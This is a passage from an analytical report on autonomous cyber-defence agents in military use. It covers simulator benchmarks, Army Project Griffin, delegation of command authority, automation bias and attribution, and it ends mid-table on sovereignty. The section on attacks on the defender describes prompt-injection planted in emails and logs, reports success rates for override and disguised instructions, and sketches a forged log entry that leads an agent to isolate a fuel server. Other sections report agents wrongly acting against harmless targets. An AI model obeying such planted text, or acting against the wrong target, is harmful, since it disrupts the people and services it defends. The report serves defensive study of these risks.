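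Rice and colleagues found another fault when they added a scripted supervisor that could give the agents orders. The simulator discards any order that arrives while an agent is still busy, for example during a five-step restore, and gives no error message. It still applies the penalty for a discarded restore. In one test of two leading defenders, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP and 35.8% of those to H-MARL ran. Holding each order until the agent was free improved their scores by 173 and 316 points respectively. A real supervisor could also send orders to a busy agent without realising they were lost, if the console accepts orders without confirming that they ran.

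### When the attacker or the network changes

A real enemy will not behave like the attacker that a defender trained against. Rice and colleagues changed how often CAGE 4's attacker makes each of its moves, so that it takes over machines faster, returns to those it already holds and spends more time disrupting services. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. Some of this rise is to be expected, since any defender would lose more against a more destructive attacker. But a simple rule that had information on which machines the attacker held, and ordered the agents to restore them, recovered 67% of KEEP's extra loss and 59% of H-MARL's. A defender with that information could therefore have avoided much of the extra loss.

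A harder test of a defender is to train an attacker specifically against it. BAE Systems did this with the winner of CAGE 2, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), which summarises research under Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD). The winner was highly exploitable, and the trained attackers were more dangerous to it than the competition's scripted ones. BAE then trained defenders against a variety of such attackers, which made the defenders harder to exploit. The newsletter gives no figures for either result.

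Results on unfamiliar networks are more encouraging. The company Trustworthy AI trained agents on 60 network layouts and reported that they could defend 20 new ones. However, GPT-4 generated all 80 layouts, so the new ones may have resembled those used in training. The Smith Institute trained agents on a nine-node network and moved them to a 50-node network, where they won 88.4% of the time.

A defender can also fail on a familiar network if somebody replaces the monitoring software. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) replayed one ransomware attack in three log formats. Their rule-based defender detected all five stages every time. But in one format, which records a process and its network connection in separate rows, it traced only three stages to the right process. Another defender, which joined the rows, traced all five. Counting only detections would have missed this fault,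 which matters because a defender that stops the wrong process leaves the attack running.

### Britain's tests for military platforms

ARCD comes closest to testing these systems on military equipment. It ran for four years until March 2025, included more than 100 research tasks and cost over £20 million. The consultancy Frazer-Nash managed the work on agents, and QinetiQ managed their evaluation.

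*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024) reports the most detailed public result, from a simulation in which several agents together defend the system that controls a ship's machinery. The defenders won more than 99.5% of the time when each attack had a 90% chance of raising an alert, and more than 97.5% of the time when that chance fell to 75%. This is good evidence that the agents tolerate missing alerts, at least in that simulation, but it doesn't show how they handle false alerts, which are far more numerous on most networks.

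The developers, led by the engineering company BMT, later installed trained agents on Dstl's replica of a Royal Navy control system. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls this a world first. The installation showed that agents trained in simulation can issue commands to realistic naval equipment, which had been a serious engineering problem. Frazer-Nash has not published how often the agents stopped an attack or interrupted the ship's functions, perhaps because parts of the work are classified.

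Another team put a "cyber first aid" agent on a Dstl drone to contain an attack until specialists can repair the damage. Frazer-Nash reported that early field trials showed successful integration, meaning that the agent worked with the drone's systems. That result does not establish how well the agent defended them. The programme also planned its first exercise with human attackers, who can notice and exploit a defender's habits. The exercise would use an emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines.

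QinetiQ's evaluation had the most useful design. *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* explains that the evaluators measured whether users of a simulated military communications network could still complete four mission objectives. They compared results with neither attack nor defence, with an attack, and with a defender trying to recover the network. They also ran the defender when there was no attack, so that any harm to the mission came from the defender itself. A commander needs these results before letting an agent act alone, but QinetiQ published the method without the figures. It did report that differences between the simulation and a more realistic test network affected how the agents performed.

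### Language models against reinforcement learning

Direct comparisons of the two kinds of agent have produced conflicting results. Castro and colleagues tested both on CAGE 4 against several attackers. A team of KEEP agents scored −493 on average, while a team run by GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547. Against an attacker trying to disrupt services, the language models did worse than no defence. They also took about 100 times as long to run.

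The comparison favoured KEEP, though, because it had trained for this simulator. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then, and the prompt did not tell the language models how they would be scored. The prompt also gave them no option to wait while an earlier action finished, and it emphasised the disruption that restoring a machine causes. The models then avoided restoring machines, which may partly explain why the attacker kept control of them. Each test also consisted of only two runs.

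In an ARCD project, the company Tulpa got the opposite result. It divided the work among several language models. One read logs, for example, and another argued for the interests of ordinary users. Together, the models averaged −125.4 in a network simulation, compared with −273 for reinforcement learning. But their reasoning often led to unpredictable or inappropriate actions, and Tulpa concluded that this limits their use where the risks are high. In another project, a GPT-4 agent with no special training won 90% of its runs on the simulated ship and 100% on a simulated military network.

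In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) report the strongest published result for language models. In their simulator, one component chooses which part of the network to defend and another chooses what to do there: place a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing. They trained a new reinforcement-learning agent for each network size, but used the same language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, for every size without further training. The table shows the percentage of steps in which the attacker captured another machine and the percentage in which it disrupted its target.

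| Machines on the network | Reinforcement learning: captured / disrupted | Language model: captured / disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.32% / 1.22% | 1.15% / 0.10% |
| 100 | 14.88% / 5.10% | 1.40% / 0.05% |
| 1,010 | 17.95% / 15.20% | 1.00% / 0.00% |

The language model did this well only when it chose both where to act and which action to take. When it chose only where to act and a trained agent chose the action, the attacker disrupted its target in 9.25% of steps on the largest network. The choice of language model also mattered. With a model of the same size that its developers had specialised for cybersecurity, the attacker disrupted its target in 11.6% of steps on that network.

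These figures come from 20 runs per configuration, with a single random seed and one scripted attacker. The simulator deducts 10 points for isolating a healthy machine, but Doppalapudi and colleagues report neither the total scores nor the number of healthy machines each defender isolated. This gap is more serious for anyone who might deploy the system, because a defender could also keep captures low by isolating machines freely. The table is therefore good evidence that a language model can contain this attacker on networks of different sizes, but it does not show whether the network stayed usable.

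In October 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, invited people to assess a language-model defender that draws on existing security documents (*Contribute to Research on AI and Autonomous Cyber Defence System*, 2025). Recruitment closed on 20 November. The results may help, but none appear to be public yet.

### A civil pilot that looked for weaknesses

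The UK government's June 2026 pilot had more practical results, but on a different task. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine government organisations used leading AI models to search their public code for security flaws. In a month they identified 407 flaws and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per flaw, excluding the cost of the staff who checked the results.

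Some flaws were serious enough to let an outsider run code or bypass a login. Others were already known, and existing safeguards covered them. The organisations fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. In one team, six AI agents examined each piece of code in turn, each challenging the one before, and then a person checked every line. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warned that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them.

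The pilot did not test responding to attacks, where a mistake can cut off a hospital ward or a fuel depot before anybody reviews it. Mistaken findings, by comparison, waste a reviewer's time. The Centre also did not publish how many proposed findings its reviewers rejected, so the pilot provides no false-positive rate even for the task it did test.

### How often agents act on the wrong target

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured wrong responses directly. Barnes gave four language models 40 simulated incidents each. In each incident, an attacker uses a phishing email to steal a password and then moves towards the organisation's data. The models could read logs, alerts and emails, and could isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset an account. Barnes scored the actions they took, regardless of what they wrote in their reports. The last column below is calculated from his percentages.

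| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Share of the incidents it acted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they usually also acted against something harmless. Barnes credits Sonnet with partial restraint because it responded wrongly in only 45% of all incidents. But most of that advantage came from doing nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents. When it did act, it was about as likely as the others to make a mistake. Barnes's scoring did not penalise letting an attack proceed, so the test cannot show whether Sonnet was right not to act.

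The models also often acted without checking trustworthy evidence about the target. Only 38% to 54% of their responses followed such a check. Newer models may well do better, and Barnes did not compare the models with human analysts. Every scenario contained a real attack, so his percentages are not equivalent to a detector's false-positive rate. They don't indicate how often an agent would disrupt a quiet network, where attacks are so rare that nearly every alert is false.

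Harmless activity that resembles an attack can quickly flood a defender with false alarms. In the ransomware test by Barbieri and colleagues, three legitimate actions triggered the same rules as the five hostile ones, so 62% of the flagged events were hostile. When they repeated the legitimate actions four times, the share fell to 29%, although the defender still caught every stage of the attack. An administrator who runs the same maintenance script on many machines would have a similar effect.

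Even in a simulator, it is hard to define a wrong response. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP was right to restore a machine 45.6% of the time by one criterion, but the figure changes if decisions are judged against the true state of the network instead of the evidence KEEP had. A commander needs the figure based on the true state to assess harm, and the one based on the evidence to judge whether KEEP's decisions were reasonable.

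### Attacks on the defender

An attacker who knows that software is defending a network can try to control that software. Barnes planted instructions in the emails and logs that the models read, and counted an attack as successful when a model used a detail, such as a machine's name, that appeared only in the planted text. Crude commands to ignore previous instructions worked in 0% to 7% of cases. Instructions written to look like normal security work succeeded in 15% to 25%, and longer or multilingual ones in at most 10%.

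At those rates, an attacker could stop a convoy without breaking into the fuel server, by planting a plausible log entry that leads the defender to isolate it. A list of permitted actions does not prevent this if isolating servers is on the list. Limiting what the defender can do to particular targets would help more, as would requiring evidence from sources the attacker cannot write to.

All of Barnes's scenarios contained planted text, so it is unclear how many of the models' other mistakes the text caused. *StateFence* (2026) has a better design for measuring this. It runs the same security tasks with clean and with tampered evidence, so any difference in the results comes from the tampering. Reinforcement-learning agents do not read instructions, but BAE's trained attackers found weaknesses in the CAGE 2 winner by behaving in ways it had not encountered.

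The error rates that matter most for a live military network do not appear to be public. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues wrote that they knew of no defender trained by reinforcement learning in use on a working network. The US Army has language-model agents on its network, but there are no published figures for how often they flag harmless activity, how often people reverse the agents' actions or how long those reversals take. There are also no public figures for how often skilled human attackers defeat a military agent, or for how much service QinetiQ's test network lost when the defender was running and nobody was attacking.

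## How a military command delegates authority to a machine

Without those figures, a commander who lets an agent act alone does not know how much risk they are accepting. Commanders take comparable risks whenever they let an inexperienced officer act without asking permission, and armies have long had rules for this. The US Army is now adapting these rules to software.

### What a commander can hand down

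Authority over the Army's networks runs from the president through the defence secretary and US Cyber Command to Army Cyber Command, and from there to a duty officer who may disconnect a depot's computer. Each commander can pass on part of the authority they hold, limit it to certain machines or hours, and withdraw it.

Under Army Regulation 600-20, the Army's basic rule on command, commanders can delegate authority to subordinates and hold them to account for using it, but they keep overall responsibility themselves. If a lieutenant isolates the wrong server, the lieutenant answers for that choice, and the commander answers for having left it to that lieutenant, with that training and those instructions. Without this rule, a commander could escape blame for any risky decision by delegating it.

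An agent can have permission to act, but it cannot answer for what it does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on the use of AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which excludes software. Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the commander has to own all of an agent's authority and risk, because people become answerable when they take up a post and agents don't. The share of responsibility that a lieutenant would carry has to go back to the people who approved, configured or built the agent.

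### From an order to a setting

Pre-authorisation is permission given in advance for a class of actions under stated conditions. Armies used it long before they had computers. A sentry, for example, has orders specifying when to open fire and so need not ask. Commanders can do the same for a network. The left-hand column below is an invented order from the depot's commander to the officers on night watch, and the right-hand column is the same order as software settings.

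| Order to the night watch | Setting in the software |
|---|---|
| Between 18:00 and 06:00 | The rule is active during those hours |
| you may isolate any workstation | Permitted targets: machines listed as workstations in the inventory |
| if you are almost certain an intruder controls it. | Confidence threshold: 0.9 |
| Leave the servers alone and call me. | Servers: ask for approval |
| Isolate no more than five machines an hour. | Limit: five an hour, then stop and alert a person |
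| Write down what you do, and be ready to reverse it. | Automatic log, with a stored command to undo each action |

The settings on the right make up an action envelope, the set of actions, targets and conditions within which the system may act alone. They are less open to interpretation than the order, in which two officers may understand "almost certain" differently. But a lieutenant who knows that the convoy planner has borrowed a workstation for the night would telephone before disconnecting it, whereas the software relies on the workstation's label in the inventory. An officer may also notice that an order no longer fits the situation, while a setting stays in force until somebody changes it, even if the commander who approved it has moved to another post.

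The 0.9 setting works as the commander intended only if the software's estimates are well calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the machines it rates at 90% really are compromised. If they are, and the agent isolates 200 workstations a month, the commander should expect at most 20 mistakes, a number they can weigh and defend. If the software is overconfident and only half of the isolated machines are compromised, the same setting produces 100 mistakes a month, and the commander has unknowingly approved a much higher error rate.

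Tools for enforcing such settings already exist. *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, guidance from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, describes how they work. An organisation first writes down its access rules and the risks it will tolerate. Software called a policy decision point then compares events with those rules, and a policy enforcement point carries out the result, for example by ending the connection of a user whose behaviour has become abnormal.

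US Cyber Command also issues orders that raise or lower the level of protection across the Pentagon's networks. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (2025) describes carrying out these orders as largely manual, inconsistent and error-prone, and presents a prototype that applies them automatically from one place. A commander using the prototype still decides whether the situation calls for a higher level. Under the depot's settings, the software also determines whether the conditions for acting are met. The Army is now buying software that does this.

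### Project Griffin

Project Griffin, in which agents respond to cyber attacks, began with an exercise early in 2026. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, brought about 15 technology companies to the Pentagon and asked how the Army could respond if an enemy launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once. According to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, the exercise led to about 20 possible capabilities, which Pugh narrowed to three projects, including Griffin.

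The Army issued its solicitation in August for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON, and gave companies about a week to reply. According to the notice, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON receives alerts from the Army's many sensors and separates real threats from false positives. When an event meets set thresholds, IRON analyses the context and then acts, for example by isolating a machine or blocking traffic. It acts through security tools called enforcement points, such as Microsoft's Defender antivirus.

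DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* describes the controls that the Army wants over IRON:

- **Confidence thresholds.** Administrators can set, adjust and audit the thresholds that determine which level of response IRON may take.
- **A master kill switch.** It stops pending autonomous actions at the higher levels within seconds.
- **An undo function.** It reverses the commands that agents have sent to the enforcement points.
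- **An audit trail.** IRON records every action it takes, by opening and updating a service ticket.

These controls cover seven kinds of action for now, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. The published accounts do not list all seven.

The kill switch can stop only an action that has not yet happened, so it is useful only if the Army also builds in a delay before serious actions. The undo function reverses a command but not its consequences. For example, it can reconnect the depot's fuel server, but it cannot help a convoy that has already left without fuel. Patching is particularly hard to undo, because installing a patch may restart a machine in the middle of a job, and removing the patch does not recover the interrupted job.

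An administrator may be able to widen IRON's powers just by changing a threshold, whereas widening a lieutenant's powers takes an order from someone who holds those powers. If the threshold is well calibrated, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the maximum share of wrong actions the commander should expect from 10% to 40%, and those actions can affect the Army's own users. DefenseScoop reports that Pentagon and Army administrators will be able to make such changes, but not whether a commander has to approve them. The Army could treat each change as an order, with a name and date attached, and the audit function would make that easy to check.

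More than 100 companies or teams responded. The Army cut the list to ten and then, in October, to Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, which share the $2.6 million. Harper reports that World Wide Technology is working with Crogl to connect agents to the tools that cyber teams already use. The budget is small for a military purchase and pays for a trial rather than defence of the Army's whole network.

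The Army has asked for software that can act without human approval but has not announced that it will let IRON do so. Pugh spoke of agents that respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's purchases for defensive cyber warfare, raised the concern that enemies will attack the agents themselves.

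### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command will run Griffin, but it already has its own agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people that builds agents and trains each one for a human job, such as data engineer or network analyst. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that the team had working agents after about 45 days. By August the command had 17 teams, some made up of agents, searching the Pentagon's network for intruders every day.

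The agents gain authority in stages. After training in a sandbox, they work on the live network while people check the results, correct mistakes and retrain the agents. The command's governance board then approves unsupervised work task by task. Lieutenant General Eubank said in October that the command starts with limits based on what human operators have learned and loosens them as the agents improve.

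Armies promote people this way, but a person who can do a hard task can usually do the easier ones too, whereas the abilities of AI models are uneven. Nichols cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. The board's practice of approving tasks rather than job titles therefore makes more sense than trusting an agent to isolate servers because it performed well as an analyst.

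Eubank said in August that an agent that makes a mistake learns the right method and then retrains itself, but the command has not said publicly whether a retrained agent has to go back to the board.

Nearly all the public evidence on how these agents have performed comes from Eubank. According to Ceder, he said at an Army conference in October that all work has a human in the loop. Lawrence reported that he also said there that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", and that he credited this to the command's tight framework. In August he had said that people were responsible for all risk and that no agent was allowed to assume risk on its own.

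These are statements by the general in charge of the programme, and he didn't define "strayed". An agent could stay within its permissions and still isolate the wrong machine every day. A log of its actions and of how often people reversed them would be much better evidence. He also expects this stage to pass. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), he told reporters in April that if AI only augments people, "then we're going to be more behind than we believe".

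### The rule on autonomous weapons leaves out cyberspace

The US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to autonomous cyber-defence agents. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

For the weapons it covers, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people think it does. In 2021 an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said publicly that policy demanded a person in each decision to engage, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that no such rule existed. The Army's human-in-the-loop practice would go further than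 the directive requires even if the directive applied to cyberspace.

Removing the exclusion might also add less oversight than it seems. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But it waives this review for supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or overwhelming attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. It also exempts systems that are not weapons, which would reasonably include software that disconnects one of the Army's own workstations.

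The loss of the directive's rules on testing and design is more serious. The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. If a system changes, the services must check whether it needs retesting. These rules would all suit a defensive agent, particularly one that retrains after its mistakes.

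The 2023 text may soon change. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026 (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No new version seems to be public, so the 2023 wording is the best available guide.

Several other rules partly cover autonomous cyber-defence. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles apply to cyber systems as well as weapons. They make personnel responsible for how they develop and use AI, and require auditable methods and systems that people can switch off. Griffin's audit trail and kill switch implement the last two requirements. Joint military doctrine on cyberspace distinguishes defence inside the military's own network from action on other people's computers, which needs separate authority. NSPM-11 requires national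 security AI to be reliable and controllable, and orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems.

The memorandum is less clear about who is responsible for mistakes. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But the clause that makes commanders accountable concerns free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and doesn't mention operational failures such as a convoy leaving without fuel.

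General principles do not guarantee much in practice. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). An agent's day-to-day limits are therefore mostly those its own command writes and enforces.

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, and requires "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles for responsible use, revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes both in a comparison of allied standards. Under either rule, a person must be responsible for a cyber-defence agent. But like the American directive,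 both leave the command to make the hard decision about what is "appropriate", and a veto that looks appropriate on paper may achieve little in practice.

### The Patriot shootings

Air-defence crews have supervised automatic systems for decades, and their record shows how well a human veto works. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, describes a missile defence system that can fire within preset limits once all its parts report that they are ready. He warns that such automation becomes risky in situations its designers did not foresee. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews twice shot down friendly aircraft in such situations.

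On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they were based on missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had little access to information from other units. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

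On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to draft the original Directive 3000.09, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The operators' screens showed what appeared to be a ballistic missile. An officer had the launchers moved from standby to ready but gave no order to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

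A human was in the loop when the Tornado's crew were killed, because soldiers approved the launch. But nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer whose output they were supposed to check. In the F/A-18 case a human was on the loop and could in principle have stopped the launch, but an earlier setting meant that the officer's order had the effect of permission to fire. Griffin's administrators could make the same kind of mistake if reconnecting a tool or changing a response level released pending actions.

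The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had also engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and had probably destroyed every one. Over the same period coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,500 for each of those missiles. The board pointed out that with so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very small error rate could lead a Patriot to fire on one. Network defenders have the same problem with false positives, because most of the traffic they monitor is legitimate.

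The board also found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for the Army for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at watching a mostly reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds. This evidence suggests that a supervisor with a veto makes a real decision only if they have time to use it and some information from a source other than the machine.

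### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

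Trained professionals also show the effect seen in laboratory students. In an earlier simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning that their other instruments did not support. Many of them later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

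Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI helps. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 people in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. Nobody's safety depended on the answers in this survey experiment, so it is weaker evidence about a night watch than the simulator studies. It does suggest that a short introductory course could make supervisors rely too much on AI.

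Suppose the depot's agent recommends 200 isolations a month, of which 20 are wrong, and an officer has to approve each one. If the officer accepts wrong recommendations as often as Skitka's students did, 13 of the 20 mistakes will still happen. Requiring approval therefore prevents seven wrong isolations but delays 180 correct ones. That might be worth it for a server but probably not for a workstation.

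A command could measure this by mixing known false recommendations in with the real ones, as airport security does with images of weapons in luggage, and counting how many its officers reject. It could also require the officer to check one fact that the agent did not supply. At the depot, that means telephoning the supply officer whose account logged in at 02:00. An officer who relies only on the agent's summary to approve a recommendation is in much the same position as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

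### Is advance permission a human decision?

If approving each action can be a weak check, permission given in advance may involve at least as much human judgement. Its defenders argue that a person still makes the decision, but earlier. The depot's commander chose the machines, the hours and the threshold, and accepted that some isolations would be wrong. The commander also had time to consult a lawyer and the test results, whereas the Patriot crew had a minute to decide.

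Burak Oktenli makes the opposing case in a 2026 commentary for West Point's Modern War Institute. If a system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, he argues, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". The depot's commander approved a class of isolations without knowing that this one would cut off a supply officer working late in a hotel. Oktenli adds that a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks permissible, so approving every step does not mean the commander has approved the result.

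Oktenli is right that an ordinary chain of command does not cover an agent that isolates a workstation. The usual reply is that commanders seldom know the particular case even when their subordinates are human. A general who orders a battalion to hold a bridge does not choose whom each soldier fires at. But the comparison fails because the soldier looks at the person before firing, while nobody has looked at the workstation when the agent isolates it.

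A commander who gives permission in advance has still made a real decision about an individual case if hardly any likely fact about that case would have changed the commander's mind. This is true of a workstation that loses its connection for ten minutes at night, and the supply officer's lost ten minutes are exactly what the commander agreed to accept. For the fuel server, it matters a great deal whether a convoy leaves at dawn, and the software's settings contain nothing about convoys. Advance permission is therefore not a real decision about the server. Raising the server's threshold would not change that, because the convoy's departure has nothing to do with how certain the attack is.

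Oktenli's remedy is to build the commander's authority into the system. As in the *PocketAgents* design described earlier, a mechanism outside the AI model would check permission at the moment of action. The system could take low-stakes, reversible actions on its own. Before a high-stakes action, it would wait a fixed time for authorisation and abort if none came. In April the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, Sutton (2026), similarly told Congress that AI would allow the Pentagon to automate cyber activities in lower-risk areas.

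The rule to abort suits a missile better than a network defence, because malware that destroys data keeps spreading while the system waits. The rule makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, but even then a commander who chooses it accepts in advance the loss of whatever the attacker destroys before a person responds.

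## Neutralising an attack on computers the state does not own

Neutralising an attack means stopping it from working, either inside one's own network or at the computers it comes from. A commander can decide in advance to risk the command's own computers, but has no right to accept that risk on behalf of a hospital in another country whose server an attacker has hijacked.

### A hijacked hospital server

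Suppose malware has entered the supply depot's network and begun wiping its computers one by one. It receives commands from a server at a hospital in a neutral country, meaning one with no part in the dispute. An intruder broke into the server weeks ago without the hospital noticing, and staff still use it to send blood-test results to the wards.

The depot's system could respond in four ways:

1. Block all traffic to and from the hospital at the depot's own firewall.
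2. Enter the hospital's server and read its logs, to find out where the orders really come from.
3. Enter the server and delete the attacker's program.
4. Shut the server down.

Reading the server's logs does not by itself stop the attack. Blocking traffic, deleting files or shutting down the server cuts off the attacker's orders, at least until the attacker finds another route, but a shutdown also cuts off the blood tests. Deletion carries a less obvious risk, because the system has not operated on this server before and cannot determine what else depends on the files it removes.

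In *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a commentary for Japan's defence research institute, Yamaguchi (2025) describes how carefully the FBI handled a similar problem. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had used malware to take over old routers in American homes and small offices. The FBI made the malware report the address of each infected router and picked out those inside the United States. It tested its deletion command on Cisco and Netgear routers to check that nothing else would break. It asked a court for 14 days to do the work and arranged for internet providers to tell the owners. Developers of an automatic system could test a deletion command on common types of server beforehand, but not on this hospital's.

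### Working out who is attacking

Technical attribution means working out which computer, group or state an attack came from. The computer is usually the easiest to identify because network traffic carries a return address, but that address can be false. In a flood attack, which tries to overwhelm a network with traffic, the sender needs no replies and can write any address on each packet. Forgery is much harder when two machines have to exchange messages, so an attacker who needs replies hijacks someone else's machine and relays the messages through it. Volt Typhoon used hijacked American routers so that its traffic would carry their real addresses and appear to come from inside the country.

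According to *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), a briefing by the Japanese government's cyber office, 99.4% of the attack-related traffic that police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. That explains why Japan wanted powers it could use abroad, but a foreign address does not prove that the attacker is there.

Identifying the group takes longer. As Yamaguchi points out, nobody can watch the attacker press the key, so analysts compare the attack's methods, choice of victims and any control servers with those of earlier attacks. They may need logs from the hospital, and those logs could lead to another hijacked machine in a third country, whose owner would also have to cooperate. Attackers can also plant misleading traces. Linking the group to a government usually takes intelligence that no defensive system holds.

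Doubt accumulates along this chain. Suppose analysts are 95% sure that the hospital's server is sending the orders. If it is, they are 80% sure which group controls it, and if they are right about the group, 80% sure that it works for a particular state. Their confidence in the whole account is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 61%. Being 95% sure about the server would justify blocking it at once, but 61% would be a poor basis for accusing a government.

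An attacker can exploit a system that replies automatically. Someone who wants to knock out the hospital could send the depot hostile packets with the hospital's address on them, and the depot's system would do the damage without the attacker having to break into the hospital. Requiring a two-way exchange before replying would defeat this crude forgery, but not an attack relayed through a hijacked hospital server. A higher confidence threshold would not help against a relay either, because the system could correctly identify the hospital's server as the source of the attack, with complete confidence, even though the hospital was a bystander.

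### MonsterMind

In August 2014 *Wired* published James Bamford's interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked NSA documents. Snowden described a programme called MonsterMind, then in development, that would scan internet traffic for the start of foreign attacks, block them automatically and counterattack without human involvement. He objected that attackers could forge the origin of an attack. Someone in China might make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then retaliate against a Russian hospital. He also objected that the system would need access to nearly all private communications entering the country.

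The public account of MonsterMind rests on Snowden's word. The NSA declined to discuss it, and no published document seems to show a design, a test or a response that the system sent. Firing back could have meant anything from breaking a connection to destroying data. If Snowden was right, American officials took automatic retaliation seriously enough to start building it, but that is not evidence that they ever switched it on.

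### Sovereignty

Lawyers were late to consider automatic responses to cyberattacks. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) observe that debates about cyber operations and about autonomous weapons had developed separately, in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume from NATO's cyber defence centre. UN experts on autonomous weapons avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding guide to the law on cyber operations, acknowledges that some software acts on its own but does not examine the legal consequences.

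*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence* (Haataja, 2024), a study for the Australian Army's research centre, concludes that no new rules are needed to analyse these systems. The software is a tool of the state that uses it, and legality depends mainly on its effects. The depot may drop the hospital's traffic at its own firewall because this has no effect on computers abroad. Anything done to the hospital's server raises the question of sovereignty, a state's supreme authority within its own territory.

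States disagree about which intrusions violate it. The table applies their positions, as Haataja and Yamaguchi describe them, to the hospital.

| Position | Who holds it | Deleting the attacker's program | Shutting the server down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised entry violates sovereignty | African Union; France and Iran appear to agree | Violation | Violation |
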